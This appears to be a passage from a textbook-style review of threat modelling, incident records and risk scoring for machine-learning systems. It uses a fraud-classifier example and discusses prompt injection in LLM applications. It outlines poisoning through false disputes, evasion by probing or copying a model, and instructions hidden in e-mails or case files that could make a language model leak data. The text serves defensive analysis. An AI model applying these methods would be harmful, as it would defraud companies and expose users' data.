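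Some of these risks point to threats missing from the eight above. For example, an attacker may control when data arrive. The payment company treats a payment as honest if nobody has disputed it after six weeks, so a cardholder working with a thief could wait until the seventh week to dispute a fraudulent payment. The fraud would then enter the training table as an honest payment and stay that way until somebody corrected the label.

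Another risk is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs become its later inputs. The classifier decides which payments analysts label by hand. If the analysts can see the score, they may tend to agree with it. Suppose false disputes have taught the model to block a small shop's customers. Analysts who trust the high scores would label these payments as fraud, and the model could keep blocking the customers after the false disputes stop. The company could prevent this by hiding the scores from analysts or letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through.

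MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers, and sorts techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage. According to Mauri and Damiani, it draws on demonstrations by security teams, observations of real attacks and academic research, and includes case studies. At the time of the 2020 interviews, security teams had no searchable catalogue of attacks on models, a gap that ATLAS partly fills.

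ATLAS is useful for analysing attacks that take several steps. For example, a gang might collect approvals and refusals, build a copy of the classifier, test payments on the copy, and only then use its stolen cards. A team working from a diagram tends to consider one element at a time, but a team that follows the attacker's stages can ask what would interrupt the attack at each one. However, ATLAS catalogues known techniques, so it has no entry for a trick that depends on one company's six-week rule.

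### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three of these methods on a real design. In June 2025 they searched a research database and found 337 papers, eight of which described suitable methods. They wanted methods for generative AI already tried in a case study, but had to relax the case-study requirement to get three: the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI. They left out STRIDE-AI because it was made for conventional machine learning.

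The system belongs to a small company. It reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them, using language models rented from Microsoft's cloud service. Its data-flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. The researchers examined only the four processes that use language models and the 11 flows into and out of them.

They then compared the threats they found with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks drawn up by security practitioners. One category, weaknesses in the databases that help a model look up text, did not apply to this system. The results for the other nine were:

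| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency (the model can do more than it should) | No | No | No |
| Leak of the operator's hidden instructions | No | No | No |
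| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption (overload or runaway cost) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support. It covered the same four categories as ADMIn but located these threats in more places. The processes and flows listed under each category add up to 21 for ThreatFinderAI, 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-Service framework. The AI-as-a-Service framework also missed prompt injection, which is a more serious difference because this system reads e-mails from outsiders.

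All three methods left five categories empty. The supply chain matters to a company that rents its models, but none of the methods had symbols or catalogue entries for items such as outside machine learning libraries. Misinformation matters to a company that sells reports. The researchers also found that the methods gave little help with threats that involve people, such as employees who rely on a model's answer without checking it, and they recommend that diagrams show who is responsible for checking outputs.

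What the researchers chose to examine may have contributed to these gaps. Unsafe handling of output, for example, happens in the parts of a system that receive the model's text, but the researchers did not examine anything beyond the flows that leave the model. Matching threats to OWASP categories also required judgement, although they left a category empty when the match was unclear.

In *Beyond STRIDE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in STRIDE through a different comparison. They derived 27 requirements for AI services with STRIDE alone and 103 with eight methods together. They counted the requirements themselves, and the larger total includes some on topics such as fairness, which STRIDE was never meant to cover. But using one of the added methods, which comes from safety engineering, they also found cases in which an AI agent causes harm through actions it has full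 permission to take. Such cases are hard to find by looking for attackers and broken rules.

A team can fill some of the gaps by adding more to the diagram. The payment company's diagram includes the makers of software libraries as an outside party, so the questions at flow 9 lead to a supply-chain threat. An AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of a system's components, would show which suppliers to include. A book chapter from No Starch Press recommends it as an aid to threat modelling. The diagram also includes the analysts, so the team can ask there whether the analysts trust the score too much.

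### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating on all seven, and its ratings were particularly good for finding threats specific to generative AI and for the effort regular use would take. ADMIn was rated lower than the other two methods for finding important threats, revealing threats the team would have missed, suggesting remedies and fitting into existing work.

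Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that this was partly because one of ADMIn's three main categories covers attacks on the model, which matter less to a company that rents its models. This is weak evidence against the argument that starting from attacks is better for organisations that buy AI, since the ratings come from seven people at one company and are based on a report. None of the seven had applied the methods, so their ratings of effort are guesses.

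The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have discovered on its own that data could leak through cloud services. All three methods received their lowest ratings for threats that involve people, which matches the gaps in the table. To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted templates or checklists, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to the ticket system they use to track their work.

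The trial shows that the methods can give a development team new information. We can't tell from it what share of the system's real weaknesses they find, because nobody knows the full number and OWASP's list contains only common types. The researchers also did not report how many of the suggested threats were irrelevant, which matters because a method that suggested every threat for every part of the system would have achieved perfect coverage.

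### Missed threats, effort and expertise

Analysts overlook threats even in ordinary software. A 2015 study by Scandariato and others, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found that STRIDE was relatively slow and that its users missed threats. Asking about all six classes of threat at each of the 46 elements in the small company's diagram would mean 276 questions, or 23 hours of meetings at five minutes per question. STRIDE reduces the number of questions by assigning only some classes to each kind of element, and the team can begin with the elements that outsiders influence.

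Software can speed up the search for threats, but people still have to sort the results. In *Vulnerabilities of the Open Platform Communication Unified Architecture Protocol*, Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 88 threats for one industrial communication standard, and the study's summary presents 30 of them as the main ones. A tired team sorting such a long list may delete a serious threat along with the irrelevant ones.

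The test of ThreatFinderAI by von der Assen and colleagues offers some evidence on whether a catalogue can replace expertise. Four experts in cybersecurity, AI security and data science first found 44 threats in the design of a medical data platform. Seven people without security knowledge then modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, had found all relevant threats.

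This is encouraging, but the tool made the task easier than it sounds. Its catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts', so participants only had to recognise threats, not think of them. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would also have found everything. According to the paper, users still had to discard less relevant threats, but it doesn't report how many they wrongly kept. The researchers attribute the success to knowledge of AI. Three of the four participants with such knowledge found everything, compared with one of the three without it, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction 37% of the time.

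People recognize an attack more easily than they recall one, as the answers about poisoning in the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggested. A checklist therefore helps a team that does not know the attacks, if the team can answer the questions. Answering "Who can contribute to the training data?" takes knowledge of the company, and an engineer who has never heard of poisoning can find the answer by following the disputes. Marshall and colleagues also ask whether the training algorithms are mathematically resilient to adversarial inputs, and a team that does not know what such inputs look like will leave this blank or write "yes".

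A team that mistakenly believes outsiders cannot reach its data will answer even a factual question incorrectly. Instead of accepting a yes or no, the payment company could require the team to name every form, file and supplier that feeds the training table.

Early choices about what to protect can also lead analysts to miss threats. In a second test of ThreatFinderAI, a law firm planned to have a language model draft letters from customer records and case files. The firm chose confidentiality as its goal and customer data as its main asset, and set aside the case files because a third party supplied them. It then filtered the tool's suggestions by what it wanted to protect, which left three ways data could leak. These did not include instructions hidden in a case file, which could make the model reveal customer data, because the firm had not treated the case files as something to protect.

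Catalogues also reflect what researchers have chosen to study. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) covers 52 papers on threats, of which 30 deal with attacks on models, 15 with attacks on data and only seven with the wider system. The payment company's rule for late disputes is a weakness in the wider system, the sort that a list drawn from this literature would tend to omit.

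A team can roughly estimate how much it is missing by letting two groups work separately. Suppose one group finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's threats, so its 15 are probably about half of all there are:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the groups found 25 threats, so about five remain to be found. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. If neither group has heard of backdoors, both lists will omit them, the overlap will be misleadingly large, and the estimate will be too low. The payment company would get a more accurate estimate and a better list if one group included somebody from customer service and the other included somebody who has studied attacks on models.

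## How often attacks happen and who needs to defend against them

The payment company's table of threats contains no likelihoods. To estimate them, the team would want to know how many comparable systems come under attack each year, but nobody has reliable figures. The available records are either very small or mix attacks with other events, and researchers disagree about whether few recorded attacks mean low risk.

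### Thirty-two incidents

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected incidents in a database of 32 AI security incidents, which is tiny compared with the academic literature on attacks. The paper analyses what the attackers targeted and wanted, what caused each incident, and what could have reduced the harm. Earlier public reports reveal little about motives because they leave out crucial information about the company and its application.

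Many of the incidents happened because an organisation had not followed established practice in security or privacy-enhancing technology. Where attackers targeted the AI directly, access control might have helped somewhat, but Grosse and colleagues found little research on best practice for such cases. These findings support the start-up's choice to secure its database before worrying about membership inference, but they are less reassuring for the payment company, whose attackers can use the ordinary dispute form. Incidents with familiar causes are easier to recognise, so the collection may overstate their share.

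The number 32 says nothing about frequency, because nobody knows how many systems it came from or how many attacks on them went unrecorded.

### What counts as an incident

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare this collection with eight others. The current version of their paper gives these numbers of entries for July 2026:

| Collection | Entries | What it covers | Sources |
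|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Attacks on AI, other security incidents, ethical problems, harmful uses of AI | Research papers, media |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Security in general | Registered users |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Attacks on AI | Registered users |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Over 1,500 | All four kinds in the first row | Research papers, media |
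| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | All four kinds | Research papers, media |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | Harmful uses of AI | Media |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | All four kinds | Research papers, media, registered users |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Attacks on AI, other security incidents, ethical problems | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | All four kinds | Research papers, media |

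The largest collection has more than 500 times as many entries as the smallest, mainly because the two count different things. The OECD's tracker is mostly automated and added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That number could rise because there are more incidents, or just because there is more news about AI.

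Bieringer and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which an AI security incident affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, for example to people's health, legal rights or property. False disputes that make the classifier block a small shop's customers would qualify, because the labels are no longer accurate and the shop loses money. If a cap on disputes stopped the same campaign from having any effect, there would be no harm and so no incident.

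Wei and Heim, who study reporting systems for general-purpose AI, also count events that could have caused harm. Under their definition, the failed campaign could be an incident. The difference matters to a team deciding whether it still needs the cap, because the team has to know how often people try to attack and can't learn that from a database of successful attacks.

The narrower definition does not mention an attacker, so a holiday season that makes the classifier's scores inaccurate and costs shops money could meet it. Bieringer and colleagues therefore ask the person reporting an incident to record the attacker's malicious intent. The payment company would often have to leave this blank, since drift and poisoning can look the same in its data.

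### From recorded attacks to actual attacks

Three things separate the attacks in a database from those that happened:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share noticed × share disclosed × share that fits the definition

Suppose that 5,000 companies have run similar fraud classifiers for two years, which makes 10,000 company-years, and that the databases contain four attacks on them. If companies notice 80% of attacks and disclose half of those, and every disclosed attack fits the databases' definition, the databases contain 40% of all attacks. That means there were ten attacks, or 0.001 per company per year. If companies notice only 20% of attacks and disclose a tenth of those, and half of the disclosed attacks fit the definition, the databases contain 1% of all attacks. In that case there were 400 attacks, or 0.04 per company per year.

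The two estimates differ by a factor of 40, although they use the same four records. Nobody has measured these shares for attacks on models, but there are reasons to think the first two are low. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, none of whom monitored a live model for attacks. Companies also have little incentive to publicise an attack that could embarrass them or attract imitators. The records can also overcount attacks, for instance when two databases list the same attack or when a researcher's harmless demonstration counts as an incident.

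An anonymous survey lets practitioners report attacks without disclosing them publicly, but they can report only the attacks they noticed. Some of the 139 practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed may also have mistaken accidental failures for attacks.

### Reporting schemes

Better reports would make at least the disclosed cases comparable. In mid-2024, Bieringer and colleagues spoke with twelve experts from fields such as AI security testing and market oversight to find out what a report should contain. Their scheme separates the vulnerability, which is the weakness, from the incident in which someone exploits it. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

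For the false disputes, the vulnerability record would describe the classifier, its intended use, and the origin of its data, code and weights. It would list the rule that turns disputes into labels as the weak point. The incident record would add which parts of the system the attackers could reach, what safeguards were in place, what harm followed, and whether other systems might have the same problem. The last two items would be particularly useful to another payment company with a similar rule.

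Three of the researchers tested the scheme by independently describing the same five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the total number of distinct labels they used. If each uses five labels and four match, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The researchers averaged 0.71 and disagreed most about how to classify harm. ChatGPT's agreement with them was lower, at about 0.55. The test was small, and the three researchers had helped to write the scheme. Some early users found the scheme bureaucratic because it asked for details they did not know or did not want to share outside the company.

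ETSI, a European standards body, chose the scheme in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging such information. The scheme does not yet cover AI agents.

MITRE, the organisation behind ATLAS, has run a site since April 2025 where companies can report attacks on AI systems confidentially, according to Anti-Corruption Report. Reporting there is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The payment company's classifier is not a general-purpose model, so the company would not have to report false disputes under this rule. Wei and Heim list enforcement and the anonymity of reporters among seven choices that shape a reporting system. Both affect the share of attacks that companies disclose, but attacks that nobody notices would still go unreported.

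### Prompt injection in the vote and in the records

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, with contributions from hundreds of experts. An earlier edition was the yardstick for the three threat modelling methods above. In a later press release, OWASP (2026) describes how the project tested the experts' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents.

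Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that OWASP based three quarters of its ranking of LLM security risks on a vote by experts and one quarter on recorded incidents. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify.

Experts ranked prompt injection first, and OWASP kept it there, although it would not have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, argues that teams work hard to defend against the attack, so fewer clear cases reach a public database and the incident count understates the risk.

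The weights alone may not explain the result. According to Invicti, the vote and the incidents fully agreed on the disclosure of sensitive information, which came second. If it was second in both, a weighted average of ranks would give it a score of 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would score

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

and would fall behind. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as the size of each lead, or adjusted the order by judgement.

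OWASP's explanation is plausible, but it could be used to explain away a low count for any threat that experts fear. Records of blocked attempts would test it, because if defences are the reason for the low count, companies should see many attempts and few successes. The choice of databases may also lower the count. Vulnerability databases are designed for flaws in products, so an e-mail that tricks one company's assistant may never be recorded in one.

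The expert and incident rankings differed most on misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that someone or something acts on. It was near the bottom of the experts' ranking and near the top of the incident ranking, and it rose from ninth to seventh overall. Misinformation often needs no attacker, because language models invent facts by themselves. A team that reads the overall ranking as a list of security risks would thus be comparing attacks with accidental failures. Excessive agency (a model that can do more than it should) rose from sixth to third, and its positions in the expert and incident rankings were largely consistent. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth.

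The count of 7,714 incidents also comes without the number of applications in use, so a team can't turn any of these positions into a probability per year.

### The argument against robust models

A robust model is one that attackers cannot easily fool. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not build one, because attacks are rare and cheaper design changes can deal with them.

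They begin with a model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of all predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. The two models cost the same per prediction when

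c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of predictions, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to reach at least 94.05%. When an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose thieves who deliberately evade the payment company's classifier make 200 payments a week, or 0.02% of the total. Each successful one costs the company 100 euros, and each wrongly blocked honest payment costs it 5 euros, so r is 20. The company could then accept a loss of about 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, or roughly 4,000 more blocked honest payments a week. With only five such attacks a week, the limit would be about 100. Whether a robust model is worth the money therefore depends on how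 often these attacks happen, which the company does not know.

The assumptions about attack success favour the robust model, since real attacks on ordinary models sometimes fail and real robust models are not immune. Raff and colleagues then account for training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. This is a serious burden for a large image model but probably a minor one for a small classifier that learns from tables. They also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary one is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because the acceptable loss pA grows with A.

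Most of their case depends on how common they think each attack is. They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge:

| Attack | Black box | Grey box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable by other means | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

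These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured frequencies. The argument about white-box attacks is convincing for models that stay on a company's own servers. An intruder who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could usually edit the patient's record more easily. Raff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything.

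The evidence on poisoning is weaker. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and found no poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the model. They suspect such attacks are too difficult. But they had removed cases that relied only on human effort, including Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which outsiders poisoned without knowing its internals. The same rule would exclude false disputes, which also rely on human effort.

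### Design changes and their limits

To defend against evasion, Raff and colleagues recommend restricting who can obtain predictions, adding human-written rules, and retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Requiring in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made this much harder without changing the face recognition model.

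Against poisoning, Raff and colleagues suggest a digital signature for each example and its label, so that any later change can be detected. This would expose an intruder who edits the payment company's training table, but not a false dispute, because the label is already wrong when the company signs it. They acknowledge that someone could corrupt the labelling itself, for example by getting a job as a labeller, but at the payment company any account holder can do so by filing a false dispute. Keeping older versions of the data would still help, because the company could return to a model from before the campaign.

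They also advise companies to check randomly chosen predictions by hand, which puts an upper limit on p. If analysts check 1,000 payments and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of payments (3 divided by 1,000). For the payment company, 0.3% is 3,000 payments a week, three times its total fraud. To rule out 200 attacks a week, the analysts would have to check about 15,000 payments and recognise every attack among them. Random checks are therefore more useful where attacks would be common.

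In one of the eight cases, Raff and colleagues see hardly any alternative to a robust model. Researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and found text that its detector associated with harmless files. When they added this text to malicious files, the detector let them pass. Anyone could buy the product and examine it at home, so the vendor could have restricted access only by not selling it.

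They also make exceptions for governments, for companies whose models end up in other companies' products, and for banks and other financial institutions, which face constant attacks because successful ones are so lucrative. The payment company probably belongs in the last group. They recommend that these organisations first assess their risks, then use robust models where the risk is highest and change the surrounding process. They expect attacks on models to become a greater concern for other companies too, because once ordinary security improves, the model may become the easiest way in.

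### Cheap attacks and limited access

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that include machine learning, rather than computing the gradient, which gives the best direction in which to change an input. It also argues that threat models should take the attacker's costs into account.

At the payment company, a gang that wants to practise evasion in private might need 300 stolen cards at 15 euros each to collect enough answers, and a programmer for 3,000 euros to build a copy of the model, for a total of 7,500 euros. Trying different hours and amounts by hand might take 60 cards, or 900 euros. If the gang expects to steal 6,000 euros, only the second method is profitable. If it expects to steal 60,000 euros, both are, but the cheaper method is still more attractive until the company limits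 the number of attempts per card.

Simple attacks can do as much damage as sophisticated ones. A thief who shops at noon instead of at night evades the classifier without doing any mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore give the company a reason to defend against trial and error before gradient calculations, but not a reason to ignore evasion. An estimate based on the effort and money an attack requires should also include its date, because a ready-made tool can suddenly reduce both.

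In another 2024 paper, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with the systems of 271 practitioners. Each attack's assumptions fitted some of the systems, but research often gave the attacker information that outsiders seldom have. So a team should not dismiss a whole class of attack as academic, but it should check what access an attack needed before using a paper's success rate. For instance, an experiment in which the attacker sees exact scores is weak evidence of how well a thief would do with only approvals and refusals.

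### Which systems need more protection

Critics of the view that attacks are too rare to matter can argue that many go unreported. This is a good objection to any estimate of p based on public cases, but it does not show that the true number is high. The objection is strongest for systems that nobody monitors. A company that has searched its own logs and found no attacks has better evidence than one that has read a short list of public incidents.

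Even rare attacks can be worth defending against if they do enough harm. Suppose only one prediction in a million is an attack, but a successful attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A model with 95% accuracy could then give up about 0.94 percentage points of accuracy for robustness, almost as much as in the example with attacks in 1% of predictions. However, ordinary errors can also do great harm in the same systems. A robust model that misses more tumours harms patients even if no one ever attacks the hospital, so the severity of a possible attack does not by itself justify using one.

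Language-model agents that read untrusted text weaken the claim that attacks are difficult or unlikely. Anyone who can send an e-mail can attempt a prompt injection, without a copy of the model and at almost no cost. An e-mail assistant also can't refuse messages from strangers without losing much of its value. But these agents support the other half of Raff and colleagues' argument, that design matters more than robustness. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP both advise teams to limit the damage from a successful injection. OWASP recommends doing so by restricting what the model may do and where its output can go, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

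The arguments therefore apply differently to different systems:

| System | Who can attack it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A sales forecast that a company trains on its own records and uses internally | An insider, or someone who has already broken in | A robust model is rarely worth its cost; ordinary access control comes first |
| The payment company's fraud classifier | Anyone with a card or an account | Limits on attempts and disputes come first; a robust model may also pay if attacks are frequent |
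| A malware detector installed on customers' computers | Anyone who buys a copy and studies it | Design changes offer little protection, so robustness matters |
| An agent that reads e-mail and can send payments | Anyone who can send it a message | Few recorded incidents are no reason to relax; strict limits on its actions come first |

The payment company can improve on public figures by counting events in its own systems. It could look for cards with several refusals followed by an approval, and for shops whose disputes suddenly increase. Some of these events will come from honest customers who mistyped an amount or did not recognise a shop's name. If analysts investigate a sample each month, the company can estimate how many attacks were attempted on its classifier, including those that its safeguards stopped.

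## Scoring and comparing security and failure risks

The payment company has to decide whether to spend its next 50,000 euros on countering drift, evasion or poisoning, so it needs a scale that works for both accidents and attacks. Several methods provide one, and they differ mainly in how they handle the unknown frequency of attacks, which some leave out.

### Expected loss

A common measure of risk is expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. For events that can happen more than once a year, the likelihood becomes a rate:

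expected loss per year = events per year × loss per event

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the classifier drifts badly twice a year, and that each episode costs 40,000 euros in missed frauds and lost sales before the engineers correct it. The expected loss from drift is 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 euros a year. Evasion campaigns are rarer, at about 0.3 a year, but each costs 200,000 euros, of which 120,000 is extra fraud and 80,000 is for investigations and replacement cards. The expected loss from evasion is 0.3 × 200,000 = 60,000 euros a year.

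Because both results are in euros, the company can compare them with each other and with the price of a safeguard. The attack rate is hard to estimate, since many attacks go unnoticed or unreported.

### Severity, occurrence and detection

Engineers often score risks without assigning money values. In failure mode and effects analysis, the source of STRIDE-AI's questions, a team lists the ways a part can fail and typically rates each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how likely the failure is to escape notice until it does harm, so a 10 means that the team would almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest scores first.

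The score multiplies ranks as if they were quantities, which is a general weakness. A catastrophe rated 10 × 1 × 5 gets the same 50 points as a nuisance rated 2 × 5 × 5.

Occurrence is also harder to define for attacks than for accidental failures. For a pump, it is the number of breakdowns in a given number of hours of use. For false disputes, one engineer might rate how often somebody tries, which could be a 2. Another might rate how often the weakness is present, which is a 10 because the dispute form is always open. With a severity of 8 and a detection rating of 9, the score is 144 using the first rating and 720 using the second. The classifier's error rate on test data does not determine the occurrence rating either, because an attacker searches for errors.

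The ratings of a security risk also influence each other. Attackers may well choose a target because the damage, or their own gain, would be large, whereas the expense of a breakdown does not make a pump fail more often. Better detection can also lower occurrence by discouraging attacks. A team that changes only one rating when it adds a safeguard will therefore misjudge the safeguard's effect.

### What an attack costs the attacker

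One substitute for occurrence is to ask whether an attack would pay:

attacker's expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost

A shop owner who wants to harm a competitor might pay 30 people 20 euros a week each to file one false dispute a week for eight weeks, at a total cost of 4,800 euros. If the plan has a 50% chance of bringing in 5,000 euros of extra profit, the expected gain is 2,500 euros, which is less than the cost. But the recruits also get refunds for purchases they really made. If those refunds are enough for them, the owner may not have to pay them, and the plan becomes profitable.

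The calculation shows which attacks are tempting and which safeguards would make them less so. It does not estimate the number of attacks per year, and it applies only to attackers who want money. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists other motives, including revenge, outrage and fame.

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, take the attacker's point of view to rank types of attack on self-driving cars by how likely they are to occur in real life. They scored the attacks reported from 2017 to 2023, sorted into eight categories. Printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers scored highest. This is plausible, because a sticker is cheap and easy to hide, whereas electronic equipment beside a road may be neither. The ranking doesn't measure how often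 attacks occur, so even the most likely type could be very rare.

### Exposure and severity

Another approach is to rate a system's exposure to an attack instead of how often the attack happens. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers on attacks such as adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion), backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying, and introduces qualitative measures of exposure to each attack and its severity.

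Their findings are mostly about gaps in the research. They call for more realistic security evaluations and a better balance among the sensors, learning methods, threat models and attacks studied. They also want more work on attacks during training, whether attacks transfer between models, whole systems and effective defences. A team relying on this literature will therefore have firmer ratings for some attacks than for others.

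The approach is practical for the payment company because it can establish who is able to file a dispute without guessing whether anyone wants to abuse the form. False disputes would rate high on both exposure and severity. Editing the training table would be as severe, but exposure would be low because few people have access. Membership inference would be low in severity. However, the company cannot use the ratings to compare an attack directly with drift, or to decide whether a 50,000-euro safeguard is worth buying.

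*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that Grosse and Alahi did not carry out a complete threat analysis and risk assessment, the car industry's procedure for security risks. Their ratings also come from research papers describing what attackers could do, so the ratings don't show which attacks happen on the road.

It helps to record how strong the evidence for each rating is. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels of evidence for threats to vehicles. At the lowest, researchers have shown a weakness in an algorithm that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At the second, they have shown it on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs. At the third, they have also found it in a vehicle or a similar test system. The payment company could likewise distinguish between attacks shown to work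 only on images, attacks shown to work on card payments, and attacks its engineers have reproduced on a copy of the classifier.

### A score for safeguards

Breier and colleagues score an organisation's safeguards without using attack frequency. Each safeguard has a weight from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with separate weights for preventing incidents and for responding to them. The organisation values its assets from 1 to 100, rates each safeguard's relevance to each asset from 0 to 5, and scores its implementation of each safeguard from 0 to 1.

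For a given asset and property, the framework multiplies each safeguard's weight by its relevance and divides the result by the total for all safeguards, so that the shares add up to 1. It then multiplies each share by that safeguard's implementation score and adds the results to get the asset's protection score for that property.

Suppose the payment company wants to protect the integrity of its fraud labels. Access control on the training table has a weight of 4 but a relevance of only 1, because it does nothing about false disputes. A cap on disputes has a weight of 4 and a relevance of 5. Multiplying weight by relevance gives 4 and 20, so the two controls' shares of the total are 4/24 and 20/24. If the company has perfect access control and no cap, its protection score is only 0.17.

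Without the cap on the list, access control would have had a share of 1 and the labels would have received a perfect score. In the paper's own example, a safeguard with a relevance of only 1 out of 5 can likewise give the most valuable asset a perfect score for confidentiality, because no other safeguard on the list protects it. Breier and colleagues reduce this danger by supplying a standard list and requiring companies to document a reason for every item they remove, but this helps only with safeguards that are on the list.

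The framework also advises on spending. It looks for the implementation scores with the lowest cost per unit of protection, and assumes that costs rise steeply at first, level off, and rise steeply again near perfection. For an implementation score S, the formula is

cost = ((2S − 1)³ + 1) × maximum cost / 2

With a single safeguard, dividing the cost by S gives a cost per unit of protection proportional to 4S² − 6S + 3. This is lowest at S = 0.75, regardless of what the safeguard costs or protects. In the paper's example with three safeguards, the best scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Much of the advice therefore comes from the assumed shape of the cost curve.

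Breier and colleagues demonstrate the framework on an invented organisation with three safeguards and four assets, so it is untested on real losses. The framework has no input for the likelihood of an attack, so a company that nobody attacks and one under constant attack can get the same score. It is better suited to finding weak or missing safeguards than to comparing the risk of poisoning with the risk of drift.

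### CORTEX and its composite score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, do include a likelihood, which they take from incident reports. They sorted entries in the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. A group with more incidents than the others gets a higher likelihood rating L, from 0 to 5. The impact rating I, from 1 to 5, reflects the kind of harm, who is exposed to it and which laws it might break. With the paper's settings, the two ratings give

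U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

The final score is between 0 and 1. U counts for 35% of it, and the other 65% comes from five ratings of the system and its surroundings, such as how sensitive its use is, how strictly the law regulates it and how much risk its safeguards leave. For a general-purpose assistant that is open to the public, three of the results are:

| Group | Incidents | Likelihood | Impact | CORTEX score |
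|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | 31 | 4 | 5 | 0.756 |
| Adversarial inputs | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0.653 |
| Drift after deployment | 13 | 2 | 3 | 0.617 |

CORTEX puts attacks and accidental failures in one list, but the scores are hard to interpret. The five extra ratings are the same for all 29 groups and add 0.438 to each score, so the groups rank exactly as they would by L × I alone. A group with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438. No group can score above 0.788, so none can reach the "critical" class, which starts at 0.85.

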